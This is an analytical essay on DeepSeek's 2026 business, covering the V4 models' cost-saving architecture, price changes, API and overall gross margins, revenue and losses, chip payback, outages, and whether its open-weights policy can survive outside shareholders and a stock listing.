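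Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mainly chips and electricity. Net profit is what remains after all costs, including research, training and salaries. Suppose a company sells 100 million yuan of tokens and spends 20 million on serving them. Its gross margin is 80%. If it also spends 150 million on developing new models, it has a net loss of 70 million, which investors or the founder have to cover.

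### Why V4 is cheap to run

DeepSeek's V4 models divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. The unused experts add no arithmetic for that token, but they must stay in memory. The design therefore saves the most money when many users share the same machines.

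The other saving comes from a smaller KV cache. To generate each token, a model uses the tokens that came before it. For each earlier token, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. This cache grows with the length of the text and takes up the chip's fast memory, so shrinking it lets one chip handle more conversations at once.

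V4 combines two ways of shrinking the cache. Compressed Sparse Attention merges each group of neighbouring entries into one, then uses only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily Compressed Attention merges much larger groups but uses all the merged entries.

DeepSeek estimates that when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. For V4-Flash, the estimates are 10% and 7%. The savings would be smaller for an ordinary question of a few hundred words, because the cache is already small. V4-Pro might need more computation than V3.2 for such questions, since it uses more parameters per token. The design mainly helps agents, which work through long documents or programs over many steps.

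DeepSeek went further in September with V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters to read each token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the model's cache needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk storage as the previous generation's. The cache takes up about 890 bytes per token, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes its base model as roughly equal to V4-Pro's, though it scored 45.2 to the V4-Pro base model's 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts.

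### Prices in 2026

DeepSeek cut its prices before the first round closed and raised them afterwards. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Where there are two, the first is off-peak and the second is peak.

| Date in 2026 | Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 23 April | V4-Pro | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 22 May | V4-Pro | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| 17 August | V4-Flash | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
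| 17 August | V4-Pro | 0.66 / 1.32 | 1.98 / 3.96 |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 1.20 |

The launch prices come from Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. After launch, DeepSeek temporarily cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter, then made the discount permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026). The August prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page, which defines peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, or about a fifth of the week.

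V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash in September. DeepSeek planned to redirect all V4-Pro requests to the new model, but dropped that plan, according to Yotta Labs (2026). V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices are 0.02 yuan for repeated input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output (TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*). The input prices are the same as V4-Flash's before August, but output costs twice as much.

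DeepSeek raised its prices two months after the first round closed, whereas a company using investors' money to buy market share would normally cut them once the money arrived. The September cut came with a model that was cheaper to run. The discount in May could still have helped sell shares, because investors were about to sign and rising usage would have impressed them.

DeepSeek's prices were still low after the August increase. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*.

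Repeated input can raise what DeepSeek earns from each chip, even though its price, a fiftieth of the price of new input, looks most like a subsidy. An agent sends the same instructions and documents again at every step, and DeepSeek can load the stored cache instead of processing them again. Repeats make up 97.2% of the input DeepSeek receives, according to 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. By the article's calculation, a Huawei chip processing only new text would earn 93.7 yuan an hour, while the same chip with about 97% repeats could take in 35.7 times as much text and earn 158.8 yuan. The calculation leaves out the cost of storage.

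### Recovering the cost of a chip in ten months

DeepSeek reportedly sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. This is unconfirmed, but readers can check it against the other figures.

Suppose a chip costs $60,000, including its share of the server, the network and the building. To recover that in ten months, or about 7,300 hours, DeepSeek has to earn $8.22 an hour from the chip after electricity and other running costs. If the chip processes 50 million tokens an hour, that is about 16 cents per million tokens on average. If DeepSeek's engineers double the speed and customers use the extra capacity, about 8 cents is enough, so DeepSeek can halve its price and still recover its money in ten months.

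If a chip earns back its purchase price in ten months and stays busy for five years, that price is a sixth of what it earns, and the gross margin is about 83%. The API's reported gross margin for January to July 2026 was 82.9%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation depends on the chip always being busy and its earnings never falling. But it makes the ten-month rule more believable.

DeepSeek's own figures imply an even faster payback. In October it reported revenue of $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices, on a cluster that processes 155 trillion tokens a day (刘, in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*, 2026). At that rate, the $60,000 chip would pay for itself in 66 days. However, 腾讯科技 points out that the $38 is theoretical revenue, calculated by multiplying tokens processed by public prices. DeepSeek has not fully disclosed the hardware, the costs or how much of the traffic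 was paid for. The chip could earn nothing for more than three-quarters of the time and still meet the ten-month target.

On 1 December DeepSeek published a similar figure for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, 117.9 yuan earned per chip per hour, against 318.1 for a competing chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from DeepSeek's code that the competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. At these figures, the Huawei chip would be the better purchase for serving users only if it cost less than about 37% as much to buy and run. 大G看科技 notes that DeepSeek based the figures on two hours of observation and assumed that the chips ran at 80% of capacity.

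### The 545% margin of March 2025

DeepSeek first published figures of this kind on 1 March 2025. It estimated that serving V3 and R1 for one day at the end of February cost $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which means about 1,800 chips running around the clock. Theoretical revenue for the day was $562,027, or more than $200 million a year, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. The theoretical profit was 545% of the cost, which is a gross margin of 84.5%, close to the API margin in 2026.

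ThePrint reported DeepSeek's caution that its real revenue was much lower than the calculated figure. The calculation applied R1's price to every token, although V3 was cheaper, developers got discounts at night, and the website and app were free.

Sacra estimates DeepSeek's 2025 revenue at about $7 million, 3.4% of what it would have earned in a full year at the theoretical rate. If costs had stayed at their February level all year, they would have totalled about $32 million, more than four times the revenue. DeepSeek was therefore probably subsidising its users in 2025, mostly by offering the chatbot for free. But a gap of about $25 million a year was small for Liang and High-Flyer, and they covered it without outside investors.

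### Revenue and losses in 2026

DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Its net loss was about 715 million yuan in those seven months, against 935 million in all of 2025. The average monthly loss therefore rose from about 78 million yuan to 102 million, although 张 describes the 2026 loss as smaller.

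DeepSeek's overall gross margin was 44.6%, much lower than the API's 82.9%. 张 compares the API margin with 39% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic in 2025, but those are margins for whole companies. DeepSeek's overall margin is the fairer comparison, and it is only slightly higher than theirs.

The gap between DeepSeek's two margins gives a rough idea of what the free chatbot costs. Almost all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API. If all 475 million yuan of it did, serving API customers cost about 81 million and left a gross profit of 394 million. The company's total gross profit was 212 million, which is 182 million less. That difference probably went mostly on free users, who in total would then have cost more than twice as much to serve as API customers. On these figures, the API's profit covered the cost of the free chatbot.

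Research and other costs of about 927 million yuan then turned the gross profit into a loss. In a broad sense, investors and Liang now subsidise every user, because customers do not yet pay the full cost of developing the models. But if DeepSeek turned paying customers away, it would lose their gross profit and still have to pay its researchers.

### How $70 million fits with $450 million

On 15 July The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). This can be consistent with the $70.7 million reported six weeks later for the first seven months, because annualised revenue is an extrapolation, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sacra's annualised figure of $450 million for July implies revenue of $37.5 million in that month, which leaves about $33 million for the previous six.

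Revenue that doubled every month, from $0.6 million in January to $37.5 million in July, would produce almost this pattern and add up to $74 million. The starting point is plausible, since DeepSeek averaged about $0.6 million a month in 2025. Actual growth was probably less regular, because V4 came out only in late April.

The July report must have relied on very recent sales. If DeepSeek earned $33 million in June and at least as much in July, those two months would account for nearly all of the $70.7 million. The report may also have included money customers had paid in advance but not yet spent, since DeepSeek deducts API charges from prepaid balances.

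By September annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, helped by the price rise, two people told The Information (*DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*). That is about $83 million a month, more than DeepSeek had earned in total from January to July. Liang gave the figure at an investor meeting and said that raising prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times the old level had not driven customers away (张, *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*). He was selling shares at the time, so he had a reason to present the business well.

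If the API margin held, revenue of $1 billion a year would produce a gross profit of about 5.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek's other costs were running at about 1.9 billion yuan a year from January to July. The company may have been close to profitable by September, although no one has reported that it was. But a year of chip purchases at Liang's target would add about 4 billion yuan to annual costs, which is more than the difference.

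### How long the first round would last

At the January-to-July rate, DeepSeek would lose about 1.2 billion yuan a year. The 51 billion yuan from the first round would cover that for almost 42 years. High-Flyer could probably have covered it too, with about a quarter of the fees the fund is estimated to have earned in 2025, so DeepSeek did not need to sell shares to keep serving its users.

The losses leave out most of DeepSeek's spending on equipment. In the same seven months it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including chips and rented servers, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns that subtracting this spending from revenue doesn't give the loss. DeepSeek's total costs for the period were about 1.2 billion yuan, so most of the 11 billion had not yet been recorded as costs. DeepSeek probably spent much of it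 after the first round closed in June, or on equipment that wasn't yet running.

The infrastructure spending works out at almost 19 billion yuan a year, close to Liang's target for chips. At that rate, the first round would last about 2.7 years rather than 42. According to 张, DeepSeek used more than 70% of its compute for training and less than 30% for inference, so most of the equipment was probably for developing models. If it divided the 11 billion yuan the same way, it spent less than 3.3 billion on serving users.

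### Outages and the need to buy ahead

Growth could still give DeepSeek a reason to raise money for inference, because it has to buy chips before customers pay to use them. Under the ten-month rule, a business with $1 billion in annual revenue needs equipment worth roughly $830 million, or 5.6 billion yuan. To double its sales at the same prices, DeepSeek would have to spend that much again in advance. That sum is more than High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025, but only about a ninth of the first round.

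Usage was growing much faster than that. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, V4-Flash processed 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August. V4.1-Flash processed 33.6 trillion in the week to 25 October, nine times as many as the week before, according to 中国新闻周刊's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026). DeepSeek had just released an improved version at the same price. By early December its models were processing 100 trillion tokens a week there, 大G看科技 reports. OpenRouter's figures are a poor measure of the load on DeepSeek's own servers, because other companies can host the same models. They also cover only a small part of the total, since one DeepSeek cluster can process more tokens in a day than OpenRouter records for DeepSeek in a week.

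DeepSeek's service became less reliable as demand rose. 中国新闻周刊 counted eight outages on the company's status page between 2 October and 3 November. The worst, on 15 October, lasted from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage*). That evening DeepSeek promised to credit API customers for everything they had spent from 8 to 14 October. At September's revenue rate, a week of sales is about $19 million, more than twice DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025.

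DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October and its V4-Pro API 99.74%. That is about 12 hours of downtime for V4.1-Flash and 6 for V4-Pro over the three months. 中国新闻周刊 converts the V4.1-Flash figure into 47 hours a year. During an outage, a business that has built a product on the API can't serve its own customers.

A shortage of chips is only one possible cause of such outages. Li Wangminghui, an associate professor at Tongji University, told 中国新闻周刊 that they can also come from the way a company directs traffic, isolates its systems or recovers from faults. Another partial outage on 7 November affected both APIs, the chatbot and search (outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable*, 2026). It began on Saturday afternoon Beijing time, when DeepSeek charges its off-peak price because it expects less demand. DeepSeek said only that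 it had made a repair and was monitoring the results, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨DeepSeek又崩了，官方回应* (2026).

Peak pricing is better evidence that capacity was tight. DeepSeek says the two price levels help balance demand, and it encourages customers to run less urgent work at quieter hours. According to 张, Liang also told investors in September that DeepSeek's smaller models ran well on gaming graphics chips. Using gaming chips for inference would free the scarcer AI chips for training.

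The planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia would add far more capacity than DeepSeek's customers were paying for in September. If every chip were billed around the clock at 117.9 yuan an hour, DeepSeek would take in about 165 billion yuan a year from the cluster, roughly 25 times September's annualised revenue. To fill it, DeepSeek could find many more paying customers, give more capacity to free users or lower its prices. If it cut prices so far that the chips never earned back their cost, investors' money would be subsidising its customers.

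## Whether open weights can survive outside shareholders

Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek. While Liang and his High-Flyer colleagues owned the whole company, any income they gave up this way was their own. Outside investors now own about a quarter of it, and DeepSeek plans to sell shares to the public.

Liang defended open weights at the May meeting with investors, according to the leaked transcript. He argued that DeepSeek earns its money by running models rather than licensing them, and that other companies can't run them as cheaply. He also said that openness makes DeepSeek more likely to build artificial general intelligence, and that the company doesn't keep a better model for itself.

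### What DeepSeek gives away

"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2025), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, traces the idea of open source to four freedoms set out in 1986: to run a program, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. Studying a program properly requires its source code, the text that programmers wrote.

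The closest thing a language model has to source code is its training data and the programs that turned that data into weights. DeepSeek publishes the weights and a technical report on its methods, but not the data. Other people can run, alter and share the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch. Nvidia also releases most of the training data for its Nemotron models, as Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Liang and most reporters use "open source" more loosely, to include models like DeepSeek's.

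Free use of DeepSeek's chatbot differs from open weights because the user gets answers but no copy of the model. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash in September, API customers had to accept the new model, while anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying DeepSeek, provided they keep the copyright notice. The model pages for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and its October update both list the MIT licence. Businesses can therefore build commercial products on the model, as Franzen (2026) points out in VentureBeat's report on its launch. DeepSeek could choose stricter terms for its next model, but it can't in practice take back the copies people already have.

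### Selling a service that others can copy

Open weights let other companies host DeepSeek's models without paying it, which is the obvious objection to releasing them. Some companies run the weights for their own staff, while others sell access in direct competition with DeepSeek's API. ChinaTalk infers that the business customers who bring in most of DeepSeek's revenue must be buying API tokens, since the licence earns DeepSeek nothing from companies that run the models on their own machines.

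Liang answers that DeepSeek has lower costs than other hosts. In the Chinese transcript posted by Gelonghui, he says DeepSeek's ten-month payback target means earning about six times its costs. He says Alibaba or Tencent would have costs several times higher, so an independent host could make no profit at DeepSeek's prices. He accepts that open weights would hurt a company that wanted to earn a hundred times its costs, because a host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could undercut it.

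His numbers don't quite support his claim. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan on a batch of tokens and charges 6. A host that spends 3 yuan on the same batch could charge 5 and keep 2. Hosting becomes pointless only when the host's costs approach 6 yuan. Some hosts may be that inefficient, since leaving a chip idle half the time doubles the cost of every token. A large cloud company could probably do better.

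DeepSeek may also have gone beyond the sixfold limit. In August it more than doubled V4-Pro's output price off-peak and more than quadrupled it at peak times. If the old price was six times cost and costs had not changed, the new prices were about 14 times cost off-peak and 27 times at peak. DeepSeek introduced a cheaper model in September, but Brand and Lambert cite estimates that its gross margin could be as high as 90%, which would put the price at ten times cost. By Liang's reasoning, markups that high would leave hosts more room to undercut DeepSeek than he allowed for in May.

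In October DeepSeek made hosting easier still by releasing DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). Brand and Lambert think DeepInfer is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than vLLM and SGLang, the free programs that hosts commonly use. They expect hosts to adopt it quickly, which would lower the price of using DeepSeek's models or raise the hosts' margins.

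DeepSeek also published a component that makes other companies' copies of its models handle requests the same way as its official API. It promised to release the inference code for its future models too, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). A customer can now switch from DeepSeek to another host with less work.

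This suggests Liang doesn't see hosts mainly as a threat. In the transcript he says he wants other companies to run the models and that the market is big enough for all of them. He worries that they will get details wrong and make the models look worse or cost more. He recalls a similar fear in 2025, that Tencent would use DeepSeek's weights to take DeepSeek's chatbot users, and says it didn't happen.

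Downloading the weights also doesn't give a host DeepSeek's scale. In its September announcement, DeepSeek invites companies planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch, but few companies have that many chips to spare. DeepSeek is short of chips too. When a customer goes to another host during an outage or a busy afternoon, DeepSeek loses little, because it might not have been able to serve that customer anyway. But if it builds its planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, it will have far more machines to keep busy, and each lost customer will cost it more.

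### Whether openness brings AGI closer

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Liang says definitions vary, but his own test includes learning on the job. He gives the example of telling a new employee to fetch a colleague called Wang. After two months at the company, the employee knows who Wang is and where to look, whereas today's AI needs someone to explain this each time. He expects that a model that could keep learning would go on to develop its own successor.

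Liang thinks openness helps partly because of its effect on staff. He says DeepSeek has little formal organisation and that a shared wish to make something useful holds it together. When DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of its previous level, employees cheered in the company chat. Liang believes such people would be harder to keep at a company that guarded its work.

He also argues that a company that wants to succeed needs some mechanism that limits how much it can take. AI could eventually account for perhaps a tenth of the economy, he says, and no company will be allowed to keep all of that. A company that wants 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the share is too small for a company to survive on.

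Open weights are a good way to make a promise of low prices credible. A closed company can raise prices once its customers depend on it, but DeepSeek's customers can run the weights elsewhere, so they have less to fear from relying on it. Shareholders might reasonably object that this protection limits their profits.

A bigger problem is that any lead DeepSeek gains is worth more if it keeps the weights private. In The Low Down's version of the transcript, Liang says that the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one. Publishing the weights would give every rival the same help, so DeepSeek would give away more with each release as its models got better at this.

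Liang replies that the leading companies will end up differing only in cost, timing and user experience, so keeping its model closed would gain DeepSeek a few months at most. But a few months could matter a great deal if AI were speeding up AI research. He also says he can't see what ByteDance has gained by keeping its model closed. ByteDance is weak evidence, though, because it has not been ahead of the American labs and so has had no lead to protect.

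DeepSeek has not yet had a model ahead of everyone else's. A company that is behind gives little away to the leaders when it publishes a model, and it gains users and a reputation among researchers. Liang has therefore followed his open-weights policy only while DeepSeek had the least to lose from it. He may well keep to it if DeepSeek takes the lead, but nothing the company has done so far shows whether he would.

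### Whether DeepSeek would keep its best model

According to Gelonghui's transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek releases the same models it runs itself. He said only that its strongest future model would probably be open too. Reuters, summarising a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, also described DeepSeek as "likely" to keep its most advanced models open.

One English version of the transcript has Liang saying that DeepSeek will not open-source its models, but the Chinese reads 我觉得我们是会开源的, or "I think we will open-source". This may be a copying or translation slip, since changing 是会 to 不会 reverses the meaning with a single character. The Chinese text has errors of its own, but a "not" here would make no sense, because Liang goes on to say that he sees no clear benefit in closed models.

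Outsiders can partly check whether DeepSeek serves the model it publishes. They can run the weights with DeepSeek's own software and compare the answers with those from its API. They can't detect a stronger model that DeepSeek uses only inside the company. Every developer tests models before releasing them, so the only difference between testing a model and withholding it may be how long DeepSeek waits.

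Investors have no obvious way to enforce Liang's promise or to make him break it, because he controls almost all the votes. That protects open weights from other shareholders, but Liang could still change his mind. He owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, so he would gain the most if closing its models made the company more valuable.

### Government limits on releasing models

Liang's votes would not protect a release that the government wanted to stop. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert considered the alarm about this overblown, because open-source technology would be approved automatically under the proposal. They added that it may really be aimed at sales of Chinese start-ups, such as Manus, to Western companies.

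The proposal was not yet law when they wrote. Even with automatic approval, it would turn the freedom to publish weights into an exemption that officials could narrow. Officials would be most likely to narrow it for a model that could help attackers break into computer systems, or one that put China ahead of the United States. Liang's promise would also matter most for those models.

In October the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Open weights normally let a foreign organisation use a DeepSeek model without sending data to China, but this order covers the models as well as the company. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear how the order applies to models that other developers trained with DeepSeek's help, including Nvidia's Nemotron. DeepSeek earns nothing from people who run its weights themselves, so such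 restrictions would reduce its influence more than its income.

### What DeepSeek has released since June

DeepSeek has continued to publish weights since outside investors bought shares in the company. The table lists its main releases between the end of the first round and the end of October.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | Weights under the MIT licence and a technical report |
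| 30 September | Tools for Huawei's Ascend chips | Code for programming the chips, doing calculations on them and passing data between them |
| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Weights under the MIT licence |
| 20 October | DeepInfer and deepseek-recipe | Code for serving DeepSeek's models |

The October model was an update with better reasoning, coding, agent work and image understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek also said the model finished tasks faster and gave shorter answers (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026)). DeepSeek published the new weights, though it could easily have left the September weights online and offered the improved version only through its API.

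钛媒体 reports that the Huawei tools match, piece by piece, the ones DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips. They help Liang's plan to make Chinese chips easier to use, as well as any competitor that owns such chips.

This record fits what Liang told investors, but it includes only two models, both from the Flash line. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family and says it does better than the larger V4-Pro, so the company was not keeping a stronger model back for customers. V4.1-Pro will be a harder test. DeepSeek mentioned it in September and does not appear to have launched it by early December. If DeepSeek sells access to it for months without publishing the weights, the company will have departed from what Liang described in May.

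### How companies with public shareholders behave

Zhipu and MiniMax are the most useful comparisons, because AI models are their main business and both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In February, each published the weights of a new main model, Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5. Going public evidently didn't force either company to close its models at once. But both must have done much of the work on those models before they listed, so the releases are weak evidence of how public shareholders affect a company over several years.

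Some much older public companies also release weights. Xiaomi, the phone maker, listed in 2018. Brand and Lambert report that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among open models in October. They also praise Xiaomi for publishing some of its training environments. Nvidia's shareholders likewise tolerate the free release of both models and data.

Shareholders in Xiaomi and Nvidia can tolerate free models because the models can increase sales of the companies' other products. Xiaomi sells phones, cars and appliances, and Nvidia sells the chips that other people need to run its models. DeepSeek sells little except the use of its models, so its shareholders have little else to recover their money from.

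DeepSeek would also have options between full openness and closed models. Brand and Lambert observe that licences for open models are becoming more customised and more restrictive. DeepSeek could, for example, let researchers and small companies use its weights for free but charge large hosting companies. Users could still download the models, and shareholders would benefit from the fees. If outside pressure ever changes DeepSeek's policy, a licence like this seems a more likely first step than an end to published weights.

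### What a listing would add

According to Yicai, DeepSeek still planned in November to apply for its Shanghai listing by the end of the year. ChinaTalk had earlier mentioned a report that Liang delayed the plans after the transcript leaked.

Besides accounts, a Chinese prospectus normally describes the company's largest customers and suppliers. This could be awkward for DeepSeek because Liang reportedly told investors it could buy chips in violation of American export rules. Companies can ask to leave out state or commercial secrets, but the regulator and the exchange would have to agree.

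A listing would also make it harder for Liang to speak to investors as he did at the May meeting, where the moderator asked them not to pass on sensitive figures, including the number of chips. A listed company can't give important information to selected shareholders and keep it from everyone else.

Companies on the STAR Market report their results every quarter, so investors would see the cost of Liang's choices. In the transcript he says that demand hardly changes with price at current levels, so halving a price halves the revenue. His staff might welcome another price cut, but shareholders would see the lower revenue within months. They would also notice if customers moved to other hosts after DeepSeek released a model.

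Spending on chips would also draw shareholders' attention. Liang said he would happily spend all the money from the first round on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price. He thinks accountants should spread the cost of Nvidia chips over five years and Huawei chips over three at most. On that basis, 20 billion yuan of Huawei chips would add about 6.7 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs, compared with 4 billion for the same spending on Nvidia chips. The chips might be a good investment, but DeepSeek would have to explain the losses while it was still bringing them into use.

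Shareholders who want more profit would probably push for higher prices before they questioned open weights. If demand barely responds to price, charging more is the simplest way to raise profit. But the more DeepSeek charges, the easier it becomes for other companies to offer its models for less. Shareholders could therefore go on to push for closed weights or licence fees.

If research stops producing worthwhile results, Liang's fallback is to put all of DeepSeek's effort into API sales. In The Low Down's version of his remarks, he adds that DeepSeek is a company, not a state-funded laboratory, and may one day have to depend on revenue from business customers.

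The fallback looks reasonable given DeepSeek's recent sales, but open weights would make it less secure. Liang was imagining a time when technical progress had stopped. Other hosts would then have DeepSeek's final model, its serving software and plenty of time to match its costs, so competition would push prices down towards those costs. DeepSeek might still do well as the biggest and most efficient host, but it would be unlikely to keep earning six times its costs.

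Open weights fit Liang's business better while the research is going well. He told investors he was comfortable releasing a new version every two or three months. At that pace, other companies hosting DeepSeek's models must keep adapting to new ones, and DeepSeek can have each model running efficiently before they do.

A listing would also eventually let investors and staff sell their shares. Investors who disliked open weights could then sell without having to change Liang's mind. If enough of them did, the share price would fall, and DeepSeek would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount for chips.

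The effect on staff could matter more. Liang calls a stable team DeepSeek's only core interest, and he thinks openness helps keep it together. Once employees can check the value of their shares every day, they may start to ask how much open weights cost them personally. If they still prefer to publish their work, Liang has the votes and a good reason to keep releasing open weights. If they start leaving for companies whose shares are worth more, he would have a reason to close the models to keep the team together.
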